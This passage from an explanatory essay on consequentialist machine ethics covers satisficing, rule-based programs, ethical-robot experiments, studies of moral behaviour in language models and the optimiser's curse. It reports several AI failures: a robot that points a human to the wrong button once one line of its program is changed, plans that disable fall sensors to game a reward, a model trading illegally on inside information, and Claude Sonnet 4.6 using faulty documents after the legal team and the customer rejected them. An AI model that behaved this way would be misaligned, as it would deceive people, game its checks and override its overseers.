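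Approximation helps less than it may seem to. Stenseke concentrates on exact answers partly because approximation requires someone to decide how far from the best is acceptable. If the best plan has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation has 50, the agent needs a moral reason for accepting 50. In general planning, there may also be no useful guarantee of how close an approximation will be to the best plan. Suppose we raise the utility of g₂ in the storeroom from 1 to 1,000. If the puzzle had a solution, a program that guaranteed a plan worth at least a thousandth of the best would have to solve the puzzle and could no longer just ring the bell.

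None of this refutes consequentialism as a criterion of rightness, because an act can be the best one available even if nobody can identify it. A chess position may have a best move that no player or computer will ever find. It is harder to say whether an agent *ought* to do something that it has no practical way of finding. It would be strange to say that a thief can open any safe just because he can turn the dial to any number.

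Consequentialists moved from actual to expected value to deal with the doctor Jill's ignorance, since she lacked evidence about which drug would cure John. This doesn't solve the problem for the robot in the storeroom, which already has all the evidence it needs because the position of the boxes determines whether the puzzle has a solution. Ordinary probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to anything that follows from what the agent already knows, so it can't represent the uncertainty of an agent that hasn't had time to work something out.

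### Settling for good enough

Satisficing means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one, which can take far less work. If one plan in 100 is good enough and the robot picks plans at random, it will find one after about 100 attempts on average, whether there are ten thousand plans or a quintillion.

How much computation a robot avoids by accepting a good enough plan depends on the threshold. In the original storeroom, a robot with a utility threshold of 1 can ring the bell at once, but with a threshold of 2 it has to solve the puzzle. In the worst case, finding a good enough plan is therefore as hard as finding the best one, and a designer who doesn't know what utility is achievable may not know which thresholds are easy to meet.

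Comstock and a co-author defend satisficing as a moral theory for machines in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* Their argument has two premises:

1. Human beings have a single duty that outweighs everything else, which is to bring about enough expected welfare.
2. Machines have exactly the duties that human beings have.
3. So a machine's single overriding duty is also to bring about enough expected welfare.

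The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument succeeds if they are true. Someone might object to premise 2 that machines have extra duties, such as always deferring to human judgement. The reply is that human judgement is prone to prejudice and bias. That is a reason against *always* deferring, but it doesn't show that machines have no extra duties. A program that runs in ten thousand hospitals can repeat one error ten thousand times, which might give it a duty that an individual doctor doesn't have, to let people check its decisions.

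The argument depends most on premise 1, which assumes that consequences determine what is right and that happiness is the only good. One objection is that we can't put a price on things like friendship. If John is fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15, George will be offended at being offered money at all. Comstock and his co-author reply that every attempt to program ethics has to turn values into numbers, and that patients manage to rate their pain from 1 to 10 when a doctor insists. The claim about programming ethics is too strong, since several of the rankings described earlier use only an order of priority. They don't attempt a full defence of consequentialism, and mostly point to assumptions in rival theories that they find doubtful.

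They also leave unclear what counts as good enough. They call a decision adequate if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. Yet they say that a doctor should leave Paul in mild pain if Peter, who is nearby, will die without the same medicine. Whether this makes Paul unhappy depends on whether we compare his state with how he is now or with how he would be if he got the medicine. Elsewhere they say that agents should always prefer the choice with the best expected consequences, and they end by giving machines a duty to produce the greatest good, which requires maximising.

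Satisficing wouldn't save their imagined medical agent, HedonMed, much time either. It finds *all* the satisficing courses of action before picking one, so it has to evaluate every option, just as a maximiser does. HedonMed saves time mainly by falling back on rules of thumb when it predicts that it can't finish the calculation in time. It replaces them with its own answer when the calculation is complete, which may be after it has treated the patient.

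A satisficer that stops early also faces a moral objection. Suppose the threshold is saving five people, and the robot has found one plan that saves five and another that saves ten and is just as easy to carry out. Satisficing permits either, though the robot has no reason left to choose the worse one. A sensible designer would have the robot carry out the best plan it has found by the time it stops searching.

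### Choosing a program instead of a plan

Calculating when the robot should stop searching also takes time, which is the regress that Bales described. Bounded optimality avoids it by ranking programs instead of acts. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the situations the machine will face. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed the idea in the 1990s, and Stenseke cites their work when he advises developers to aim for the best that limited resources allow.

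Suppose a robot finds a resident on the floor, and every second of delay subtracts 1 point. The designer can choose from three programs.

| Program | Thinking time | Value of its plan | Value after delay | Value after delay on a computer ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every plan | 60 seconds | 100 | 40 | 94 |
| Take the first plan worth at least 80 | 5 seconds | 85 | 80 | 84.5 |
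| Follow a stored rule | None | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Satisficing leads to better results than the alternatives on the slower computer, although it never finds the best plan. On the faster computer, comparing every plan works best. An ordinary maximising consequentialist would therefore install satisficing on the slower machine, so justifying satisficing here doesn't require a separate moral theory.

Finding the best of all possible programs may be harder than finding the best plan, but the designer can do the work in advance and needs to compare only a few candidates. The main weakness is that the choice of program depends on a forecast of which situations will arise. A program that did well on average in the designer's tests may do badly if residents fall in unexpected ways.

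### Replacing calculations with rules

Stenseke and Balkenius compared three programs of roughly these types in a small simulation with ten situations, each offering several actions with values from −40 to 40. A program could learn an action's value only by performing it. The first program tried every action in a situation, then compared all their values each time the situation came up. The second repeated any action it had found to have a positive value. The third searched like the first but stored the best action as a rule. Over 300 decisions, the second program was much faster than the first but achieved lower values. The third reached the same best values as the first in a twentieth of the time.

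The conditions favoured rules, because the same ten situations kept coming back and the values never changed. If an action became harmful, the third program would keep performing it, since it no longer compares anything. To learn its rules, it also had to perform each action once, including any worth −40, which would be unacceptable with real patients.

Following a stored rule takes little computation only if the robot can recognise when the rule applies. Stenseke notes that "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions for a self-driving car, while a robot in a classroom could do harm in countless ways. A table with a separate entry for every situation avoids the need to interpret a rule, but if each situation is described by 30 true-or-false facts, the table needs over a billion entries. To shorten the table, the designer has to group situations or actions together, and a rule for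 a whole group can be wrong for some of the cases in it.

The rule-utilitarian program by Berreby and colleagues shows how much depends on the grouping. It permits even the harmful treatment Alpha, because it puts all three treatments under one rule and their scores of −5, 5 and 20 add up to 20. But there are five ways to group the treatments into rules:

| Groups | Sums | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
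| Alpha, Beta and Gamma | 20 | All three |
| Alpha and Beta; Gamma | 0; 20 | All three |
| Alpha and Gamma; Beta | 15; 5 | All three |
| Alpha; Beta and Gamma | −5; 25 | Beta, Gamma |
| Alpha; Beta; Gamma | −5; 5; 20 | Beta, Gamma |

The program forbids Alpha only if Alpha has its own rule. Giving every treatment its own rule is safest, but it means judging each treatment separately, which the rules were supposed to avoid. Searching for the best grouping brings back the original problem, since ten treatments can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

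The sum also counts each treatment once, as if doctors would use them equally often. If doctors following the rule gave Alpha nine times as often as each of the others, the total would be −45 + 5 + 20 = −20, and the program would forbid all three. A rule's consequences depend on what people do when they follow it, so the designer needs a forecast of their behaviour as well as the weights.

This program doesn't save time, because it works out the score of every treatment before adding the scores up. It does all the work of case-by-case calculation and then returns a less precise answer. A designer who wanted a quick procedure could compare the three scores once and store the rule "give Gamma". The robot would then not need to calculate anything until a new treatment arrived, when somebody would have to compare the scores again.

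## What agents built on these rules have done

In 2014, a small wheeled robot in a laboratory chose its moves by simulating them first. Every half second, a program simulated about 30 possible next moves, each ten seconds ahead, and predicted what would happen to the robot and anyone near it. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) call this program a "consequence engine" in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. They illustrate it with a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole in the ground, and rate danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

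| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the robot moves ahead and to the right, it bumps into the human at low speed and keeps her out of the hole. The robot chooses this move because its written rule is to take a move that is least dangerous for the human. If she is equally safe whatever the robot does, it takes a move that is safe for itself.

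The rule gives the human lexical priority, so the robot would drive into the hole to lower the human's danger from 4 to 3. The rule also has a gap, because when two moves protect the human equally well, it allows both, even if one destroys the robot.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, say the working program instead scored each move with a weighted sum of four things: how close the move took the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot, whether it endangered a human, and how close it took the robot to the humans. A sum and a priority rule give the same result in the table, but they can give different results in other cases. If a collision had a danger of 6 for each party, for example, its sum would be 12, and a robot that weighted the dangers equally would stand still and let the human fall.

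### One human in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested a robot using a second robot as a stand-in for a human and a virtual hole that the second robot couldn't detect. When one "human" was in danger, the first robot left its route, intercepted the "human" and then continued to its goal. It succeeded in every run.

They then added a second "human", at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved one human 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). In videos of the failures, the robot set off towards one human, turned towards the other, and reached neither in time.

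This dithering follows from the rule. Whichever human the robot goes to, the other one falls, so the two rescues tie. Buridan's ass faces the same kind of tie, but the robot kept changing direction instead of standing still. It repeated its calculation every half second and kept no record of its earlier decisions, so small differences in position could reverse its choice halfway.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two humans, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. Even without such a rule, a robot that picked a human at random and stuck to its choice would probably have saved at least 33 of the 66 humans in these runs, since Winfield said there was clearly time to save one. This robot saved 22. The designers could also have let it switch to the other human only when that rescue was better by some margin.

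The experiment was a proof of principle under easy conditions. An overhead tracking system supplied each agent's position, a laptop ran the simulations, and the robot's model of the arena was fixed in advance, so it couldn't have responded to a new obstacle. With only 33 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 73%. Winfield and colleagues don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

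Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* defends using consequentialism because a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, while it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or virtues. That is a good practical reason for engineers to start with consequences, but it has no bearing on whether only consequences matter.

### Changing one line

The same mechanism can serve other purposes. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) set up a game with two humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human. The human had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The assistant robot knew which was correct and could walk to either button, point at either button or do nothing. It predicted that the human would follow its pointing.

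The program scored each predicted outcome by the final distance d, in metres, between a player and the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A player standing on the wrong button scores 0.08, and a player a metre away from it scores nearly 1. Let q(human) and q(robot) be the two players' scores. Vanderelst and Winfield made three versions of the robot by changing the line that combines them:

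| Version | Value of an action | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q(human) | Pointed to the correct button if the human was going wrong |
| Competitive | q(robot) | Went to the correct button itself, ignoring the human |
| Aggressive | −q(human) | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was going right |

The plots show three runs for each version and each first choice by the human, 18 in all. That is enough to show that the change works, and the result hardly needs statistics because it follows from the design. Programs like ACE keep predictions separate from values, so a hospital can easily change the values. A malicious owner can change them just as easily, and a careless programmer can change them by accident by typing a minus sign in the wrong place.

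Someone can also tamper with a robot that follows a list of forbidden actions by deleting the list, but this only removes its restrictions. Adding a minus sign to the formula a consequentialist robot uses to score outcomes makes it search for whatever will hurt people most. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots verify their ethical rules with a secure server before operating, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing misuse requires laws as well as engineering.

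### An agent that can ask

These robots had their values fixed in advance, whereas *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) treats the right values as a hidden fact that the agent can learn about. The agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden state includes the true utility function. Its goal therefore stays the same while its beliefs about the goal change, and it can't make the goal easier by avoiding information.

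Besides "Cake or Death", they work through a case called Burning Room. A person asks a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route is quick, but if there is a fire, it destroys the robot 70% of the time. The long route avoids the fire, but there is a 5% chance that the object burns first. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot, and asking costs 0.5. Without discounting, the published values when there is a fire are:

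| Policy | Person cares more about the robot | Person cares more about the object |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Take the short route | −11 | 6.5 |
| Ask, then take the better route | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask. By their own numbers, asking is the best policy only if the robot is already between 62.5% and 97% sure that the person cares more about the object. If the two possibilities are equally likely, asking is worth 5.6 and the long route is worth 5.7, so the robot should take the long route without asking.

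The short route's two values also rest on different assumptions. The −11 is correct only if a burnt robot doesn't deliver the object (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20), and the 6.5 only if it does (10 − 0.7 × 5). If a burnt robot never delivers, the 6.5 becomes −0.5. The long route is then better whatever the person says, so the robot has no reason to ask.

These errors don't invalidate the method. An agent of this kind asks when the answer could change its action and it expects to gain more than it loses by asking. However, both cases are calculations with only a few states, and they assume the person's answer is always true.

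### Language models trained on moral rewards

More recently, researchers have trained language models, which already have habits learned from large amounts of text. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma2-2b, a small open model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They trained a separate version on each moral reward for 1,000 episodes and repeated the training with five random seeds. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, and the rule-based reward penalized defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

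Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The utilitarian reward is the players' total, which is 6, 2 and 5 in these three cases. Cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other player defects, so a model that always cooperates gets the highest available reward without having to calculate the totals.

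The model that Tennant and colleagues trained with a utilitarian reward seems to have learned a shortcut, something like "cooperate", instead of learning to maximize the total payoff. When they tried it on other games, it kept cooperating even where that lowered the total. A designer who had looked only at the prisoner's dilemma couldn't have told which of the two rules the model had learned.

*MoralReason* (2025) raises a related doubt about how far what the models learned generalises. Some of it carried over to other games, but those games were very similar to the training game, and the training was long. The paper also objects to rewarding only the final choice, and trains the model's reasoning as well. This makes it easier to see how a model reached its answer, provided that the written reasoning is what produced it.

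Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, train models on examples instead of rewards. Their moral agent maximises a weighted sum:

Total = (1 − k) · own payoff + k · moral payoff

The moral payoff is what the agent would get if both players adopted its own strategy. With the payoffs above and a partner who will cooperate, cooperating scores 3 for any k and defecting scores 5(1 − k) + k = 5 − 4k, so the agent cooperates if k is more than 0.5. Against a defector, cooperating scores 3k and defecting scores 1, so it cooperates if k is more than 1/3. Lu and colleagues call this concern Kantian, but like the penalty for pushing a man off a bridge, it is not a side constraint, because a large enough payoff for defecting can outweigh it for any k below 1.

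Models without such training don't reliably behave morally when it is against their interests. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated games with a strong moral context, where behaving well could lose them money or endanger their survival in the game. GPT-4o-mini behaved morally most often, and Qwen-3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 least often, but no model did so consistently. Bad behaviour was especially common in the prisoner's dilemma and against opponents who behaved badly themselves.

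### Do language models have a ranking?

A rule that picks a maximal option needs a ranking of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have one. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because a model may be biased towards the option listed first.

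Next they fitted a utility to every outcome. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the language model picks x over y is:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If x is one unit better than y and both variances are 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time.

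The larger models' answers fit this scheme well. Fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle of preferences, compared with the 25% expected if answers were chosen by coin flips. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes.

That last finding matters because the units of this scale come from noise in the model's choices. A model that picks $11 over $10 every time could appear to prefer it strongly, even if the preference is only slight but very consistent. The comparison with gambles independently checks whether distances on the scale reflect strength of preference. Larger models did better on this check, though not perfectly.

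Some of the rankings were disturbing. For lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

Researchers have used language models' choices to calculate how many lives in one country have the same utility to a model as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's, so its stated values can differ from those its choices imply.

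The direction is more reliable than the exact figure, because small errors in the fit become large errors in the number of lives. If a is 1 for both countries, a ratio of ten means that the two values of b differ by 2.3. A true difference of 2.0 would give a ratio of 7.4, and 2.6 would give 13.5. The logarithm also has the strange implication that going from 10 lives saved to 100 is worth no more than going from 1 to 10.

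Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far above chance, given how many paintings there were to choose from, but far below the 100% that the simplest rule requires. The questions were hypothetical, so the models' choices had no real consequences.

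### Do their choices hold steady?

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models into scripted jobs that each ended in a single yes-or-no action. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, an agent for a financial service can answer a question about data privacy or just link to the policy.

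Each scenario had five wordings with the same morally relevant facts and five levels of stakes. It also had three versions: a real dilemma, and two in which everyone affected and everyone in authority favoured the same option. Each model went through 10,500 trials. Libert and colleagues measured four things:

- Stability: whether the five wordings produce the same rate of action.
- Monotonicity: whether the rate moves in one direction, or stays put, as the stakes rise.
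- Decisiveness: whether the rate is far from 50%.
- Pareto viability: whether the model picks the option that everyone favours, when there is one.

The models mostly did well on monotonicity. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended an upgrade 96% of the time when the extra cost to the customer was trivial and 2% of the time when it was half the customer's pension. The models did poorly on stability. For eight of the nine, rewording at least one scenario without changing the stakes moved the rate by more than 50 percentage points, and the largest shift was 99 points. On a score from 0 to 1 that combined all four measures, the models' averages across scenarios ranged from 0.53 (GPT-5.4) to 0.75 (Kimi K2.6). A high score in one scenario didn't predict a high score in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the leak scenario and 0.21 on the privacy scenario.

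These results and the consistent rankings in *Utility Engineering* seem to conflict but can both be right, because Mazeika and colleagues combined answers across framings before fitting their utilities. Suppose a model always acts under three wordings of a dilemma and never acts under the other two. The average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for acting. But an agent at work sees only one wording, and that wording determines its choice.

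Libert and colleagues conclude that agents based on language models aren't currently the kind of thing that alignment can apply to. Three scripted scenarios are too little evidence for that conclusion, and in one of them four models scored at least 0.98. The dilemmas were also designed to make either action defensible, so inconsistency doesn't prove that a model broke Sen's rule for incomplete rankings. Inconsistency would still be a bad property in a product, since two customers with the same problem could get opposite treatment because of a synonym.

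The errors in the Pareto trials are harder to excuse, because one option outranked the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the option that nobody favoured in about 28% of these trials on the privacy question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 37% on the upgrade. GPT-5.4 never did so on the privacy question, although it handled the real dilemma there erratically.

Settings that users never see can affect an agent's behaviour as much as wording does. In a separate test, Libert and colleagues gave seven models a scenario in which an agent can trade illegally on inside information, and varied the "temperature", which controls how random the generated text is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of 300 runs at the lowest temperature and in 53.3% at a moderate one. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature.

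### Why the top-ranked option disappoints

An agent with a perfectly stable ranking would still tend to overrate the option it picks if its values were estimates. Suppose every option is really worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, which is probably too high.

Let Φ(x) again be the chance that a single estimate is below x. If the errors are normal and independent, the chance that all n estimates are below x is Φ(x) multiplied by itself n times. For ten options and x = 1.5, this is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so the highest of ten estimates is as likely as not to be above 1.5. For 100 options, x has to be about 2.5 before the chance is similar. The averages are close to these middle values:

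| Number of options | Average of the highest estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Choosing by expected value doesn't prevent it, because the expected values are themselves estimates.

When all the options are equally good, an agent that picks an overrated one loses nothing, though it gets less than it expected. It can lose when it compares an overrated option with one it understands well. Suppose a hospital program can choose between a standard treatment, known to be worth 1, and ten new drugs that are all really worth 0. There is an 82% chance that at least one drug has an estimate above 1, in which case the program will choose a useless drug over the standard treatment. With 100 new drugs, it is almost certain to do so.

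### When the weights are wrong

Random errors at least cancel out over many options. A missing weight doesn't. Suppose a designer wants the care-home robot to prevent falls and gives each one a weight of −1, but forgets that residents like to walk about. If an hour of walking is really worth 0.1, three ways of running the home compare as follows:

| Plan | Falls | Hours of walking | Robot's score | True value |
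|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let residents walk freely | 6 | 200 | −6 | 14 |
| Walk only with an escort | 2 | 80 | −2 | 6 |
| Keep everyone in bed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot ranks the plans in exactly the wrong order. A less capable robot that could find only the first two would choose escorts, which isn't bad. This robot does worse because it can also find the third.

Searching more plans also makes the robot more likely to find one that exploits a fault in its reward. Suppose one plan in 1,000 switches off the sensors that record falls and gets a false score of 100, while the other plans never score above 10. A robot that checks ten plans at random has about a 1% chance of finding one that switches off the sensors, while a robot that checks 10,000 will almost certainly find one and prefer it to any plan that leaves them on.

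The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent learner would tamper with its reward signal. Abel and colleagues reply that this applies to an agent that seeks reward events, but not to one that knows its reward function and uses it to judge predicted outcomes. If the second agent's task were to prevent falls, it would see that switching off the sensors doesn't prevent them. This is an improvement if the reward function is based on falls rather than records of falls. But the agent will still keep everyone in bed if the function gives no value to walking.

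### Shrinking the estimates

The standard cure for the optimiser's curse is to pull each estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind. Suppose the true values of new drugs have mean m and standard deviation t, and the estimates have errors with standard deviation s, all normally distributed. The best guess at a drug's value, given its estimate x, is:

m + (t² / (t² + s²)) · (x − m)

If all the drugs are equally good, t is 0 and every estimate shrinks to m, so the apparent differences between them disappear. If t and s are both 1, the program should halve any apparent advantage. On average, the drug with the highest shrunken value does as well as that value predicts, because the shrinking already allows for the chance that a high estimate is partly luck.

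Shrinking can also change which option ranks highest. Let m be 0 and t be 1. Drug A has an estimate of 3 from a tiny trial with s = 2, and drug B has an estimate of 1.5 from a larger trial with s = 0.5. The shrunken values are 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so the program should choose B. Without shrinking, an agent tends to favor the options it has the least evidence about.

The method depends on the designer supplying accurate values for m, t and s. It also treats errors as random noise. If t and s were equal and m were 0, the robot's false score of 100 would shrink to 50 and still be the highest by a wide margin. A designer who knew that no correctly scored plan exceeds 10 could program the robot to treat 100 as a sign of a fault. Shrinking the scores also cannot add the missing weight for walking.

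### Limiting the search

Another approach is to make the agent optimise less, for example by satisficing, or by ranking the plans and picking one at random from the top tenth. If the top-ranked of 1,000 plans switches off the sensors, a maximiser always chooses it, while an agent that picks at random from the top 100 has a 1% chance of choosing it. Picking from the top tenth makes any plan at most ten times as likely to be chosen as picking at random from all the plans.

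This protection lowers the average score of the chosen plan. If the scores of the honest plans follow a normal distribution, the top tenth are on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 is on average about 3.24 above it. The protection also weakens with repeated use. A robot with a 1% chance of switching off its sensors each time it chooses a plan has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 choices. The protection also assumes that plans picked at random are mostly harmless, which may be true of tidying a cupboard but not of mixing drugs.

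A designer can instead forbid the robot from touching its sensors. Such side constraints work well against faults someone has thought of.

### Asking when options are close

The agent can also hand a decision to a person when its top options have nearly the same score. This helps when the person has information the agent lacks about which option is better. It would not have helped the robot at the hole, whose options tied exactly, because the robot had only seconds to act.

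How close the options' scores are is, on its own, a poor guide to when an agent should ask a question. The plan to switch off the sensors wins by 90 points, so a robot that asks only about close decisions would never mention it. In "Cake or Death", killing scores clearly higher than baking, yet whether three people die depends on the answer to one question. A better test is how much the agent could expect to gain from the answer, as in Burning Room. The agent should also have to ask about any plan that scores suspiciously well or is unlike anything it has done before.

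Asking works only if the agent then does what it is told. In one version of the privacy scenario from Libert and colleagues, the legal team announces that the internal documents contain errors, and the customer says he would rather read the policy online. Transcripts show Claude Sonnet 4.6 giving him the details from the faulty documents anyway.
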